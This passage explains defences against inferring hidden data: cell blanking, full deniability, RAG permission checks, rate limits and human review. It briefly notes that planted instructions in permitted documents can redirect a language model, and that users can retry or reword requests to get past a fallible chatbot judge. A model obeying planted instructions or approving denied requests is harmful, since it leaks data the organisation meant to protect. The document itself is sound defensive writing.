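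*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) sets out a standard description for such entries. Its most detailed level requires an organisation that accepts queries to explain how it divides the budget among analysts, whether it assumes they won't collude, and when the budget resets. The 16 practitioners interviewed for the paper welcomed the registry but worried about the effort and risk of publishing their choices.

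### Removing data before the query runs

Adding noise is unsuitable when one user needs exact figures and another should see nothing. A database can instead apply each user's permissions to the data before it runs any query. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the database replaces every cell the user may not see with a blank, then runs the query on what remains.

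Suppose an analyst may see the salaries of the men in computer science but not that of the only woman, which the database treats as blank. The department total skips the blank and returns $2,970,000, the same as the men's total, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. A query for the total salary of "staff who are not men" finds no salary to add. Asking whether she earns more than $100,000 also fails, because a blank never satisfies the condition. The database doesn't need to detect that any of these queries are related.

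The department total is now wrong, however, and the analyst may not realise it. If the system warns that it has left somebody out, the analyst learns that a salary is hidden. This method therefore suits cases where a user should not see a value in any form. An analyst who needs an accurate total that includes the woman's salary needs a different protection.

### Giving a language model only what its user may read

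Company chatbots often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches for documents related to a question and gives them to a language model to write the answer. The similarity search doesn't check permissions by itself, and *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing company AI systems, warns that the search can bring up sensitive documents that ordinary applications would hide.

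Checking the user's permissions before a document reaches the model works without recognising the repeat. If the model never receives the payroll file, it can't copy a salary from it, whether the user asks for "the woman's salary", "the pay of employee 4417" or a poem about her pay. Checking afterwards is much harder. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, points out that permission rules can't easily control what a model writes once it has the text. The review describes a move from permissions based on broad roles to checks on individual items just before they enter the model.

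Searching only the documents a user may read also prevents the number of results from revealing hidden documents. Suppose the system instead picks the ten closest documents from the whole company and then removes four that the user may not read. A user who receives six results can infer that four hidden documents match the question, and could reword the question to learn what they are about.

Several other details determine whether the check works:

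- **Shared conversations.** If a payroll manager and a colleague are in the same chat, the system must check both people's permissions. Otherwise the manager's access would reveal the file to the colleague. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) makes this a basic requirement.
- **Further training.** A company may train a model on its own documents, which puts their content into the model itself. The same paper's rule is that only people who may read all of those documents may use the model.
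- **Linked records.** Some systems follow links from one record to another. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a method that checks permission at every link, because a permitted record can lead to a forbidden one.

These checks work best as ordinary code that reads a list of permissions. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a language model as the filter instead, using invented roles and a set of documents. The filter was right in 85% of cases, which its designers considered promising but not good enough to deploy. A filter that makes this many mistakes also gives users a reason to reword their requests, which a list of permissions does not.

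According to the survey, protections such as permission checks often make retrieval slower or less useful. They also don't stop the model from following instructions that an attacker has planted in a permitted document.

### When visible data give away hidden data

A user may still be able to infer a hidden value from values they are allowed to see. In an example from Pappachan and colleagues, Bobby and Carrie are both university faculty members. Bobby has hidden his hourly pay, but Carrie's is visible, at $200. A user who knows that all faculty members earn the same can infer that Bobby's pay is also $200.

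Earlier systems usually protected only the exact value of a hidden cell. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale*, the original paper by Pappachan and colleagues, set a stricter standard called full deniability, under which the visible data must reveal nothing more about a hidden cell than the user could infer if every cell were hidden. For example, if staff never earn more than faculty in the same state, the visible data must not reveal that Danny, a staff member, earns $70 an hour, or even that he earns at most $200.

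The system looks for rules that would reveal a hidden value and breaks each one by hiding another cell. Here is how that might work for Bobby:

1. The rule says that people with the same state and role have the same pay. Bobby's state and role are visible, so the system hides his state. The user can no longer tell whether the rule applies to him and Carrie.
2. Bobby has the same postcode as Danny, whose state is visible. Since a postcode lies in only one state, the user could recover Bobby's state, so the system also hides Danny's postcode.
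3. The system checks the newly hidden cells in the same way and stops when none of them can be inferred.

The system prioritises cells that break several rules at once, to hide as little as possible. In a test on invented tax records for 10,000 people, choosing cells at random hid 5.3 times as many.

Pappachan and colleagues tested the protection with HoloClean, a program designed to repair incomplete data. When they hid only the sensitive cells, which recorded people's states, HoloClean recovered all of them. After their system hid extra cells as well, at most 15% of HoloClean's guesses were right. Guessing based on how common each state was would have been right 3% to 10% of the time. In another test with 1,000 sensitive cells, most queries could still access about 93% to 96% of the cells they requested, much the same as before the system hid the extra cells.

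The method depends on a complete list of strict rules. Looser patterns, such as senior people usually earning more, can still help a user guess hidden values. Pappachan and colleagues left these patterns out because almost everything in a database is loosely related, so the system would have to hide far too much. They also assume that users don't share answers and that a user can't tell which blank cells are sensitive. Partly dropping the second assumption meant hiding up to 1.3 times as many cells.

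Differential privacy doesn't close this gap because it limits only what Bobby's own record adds to the answers. An accurate average for all faculty members would still reveal his pay to anyone who knows that they all earn the same. The problem is even harder for documents because nobody has a list of the rules that connect one memo to another.

### Rate limits, fixed tables and human review

Simpler controls also apply however a request is worded. The table compares them with the methods above, using an attack that requests the department total and the men's total.

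| Defence | Effect on the attack | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with one shared budget | Noise hides the difference | Facts about whole groups, or more if the budget is large | Poor answers about small groups, and an end to new answers |
| Blanking forbidden cells | The difference is zero | Values that visible data imply | Totals leave people out |
| Rate limit | None, because the attack needs two queries | Short attacks, and long ones spread over accounts | Delays for busy analysts |
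| Fixed tables | Blocked if the office compares the tables first | Overlaps with other organisations' figures | No answers to unplanned questions |
| Human review | Blocked if the reviewer remembers the first answer | Combinations that nobody notices | Staff time and delay |

Rate limits are easy to add and work best against attacks that need many queries. Rebuilding the data on 10,000 people with Dwork and Yekhanin's method takes 10,000 queries, or 100 days at 100 a day. But a rate limit doesn't stop short attacks, such as the 32-query version of the attack on Diffix. A budget is more precise than a rate limit because more accurate answers use up more of the budget.

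Limiting attempts helps when the judge is a chatbot that occasionally makes mistakes. In the earlier example of a judge that wrongly approves a denied request 5% of the time, allowing three attempts instead of ten cuts the chance that one is approved from about 40% to about 14%.

Fixed tables let an organisation check all the combinations in advance, and a restricted query language such as Diffix Elm's is a compromise between fixed tables and unrestricted questions. But a fixed release is still unsafe if it contains too much. Dwork and Yekhanin proved that if a release of any kind, including summary tables or invented records, gives very accurate answers to more than half of a certain family of questions, an attacker can work out one person's yes-or-no secret, however wrong the other answers are. The number of questions doesn't grow with the size of the database. The questions weight people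 by different whole numbers instead of counting them, so a short list of ordinary counts may not be enough for the attack.

A human reviewer can ask why somebody wants a figure and can use knowledge that no program has, such as that employee 4417 is the only woman in the department. This works for a research archive with a dozen requests a day, but reviewing a million requests at three minutes each would take 50,000 hours. A reviewer who looks at one request at a time would also approve both totals.

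Good records make it easier to review requests together. *AGL-1* recommends logging the query, the user or agent, the documents and versions involved, and the reason for each decision to allow, deny or redact. A reviewer can use that log to see the two totals together, but by then the requester may already have the salary.
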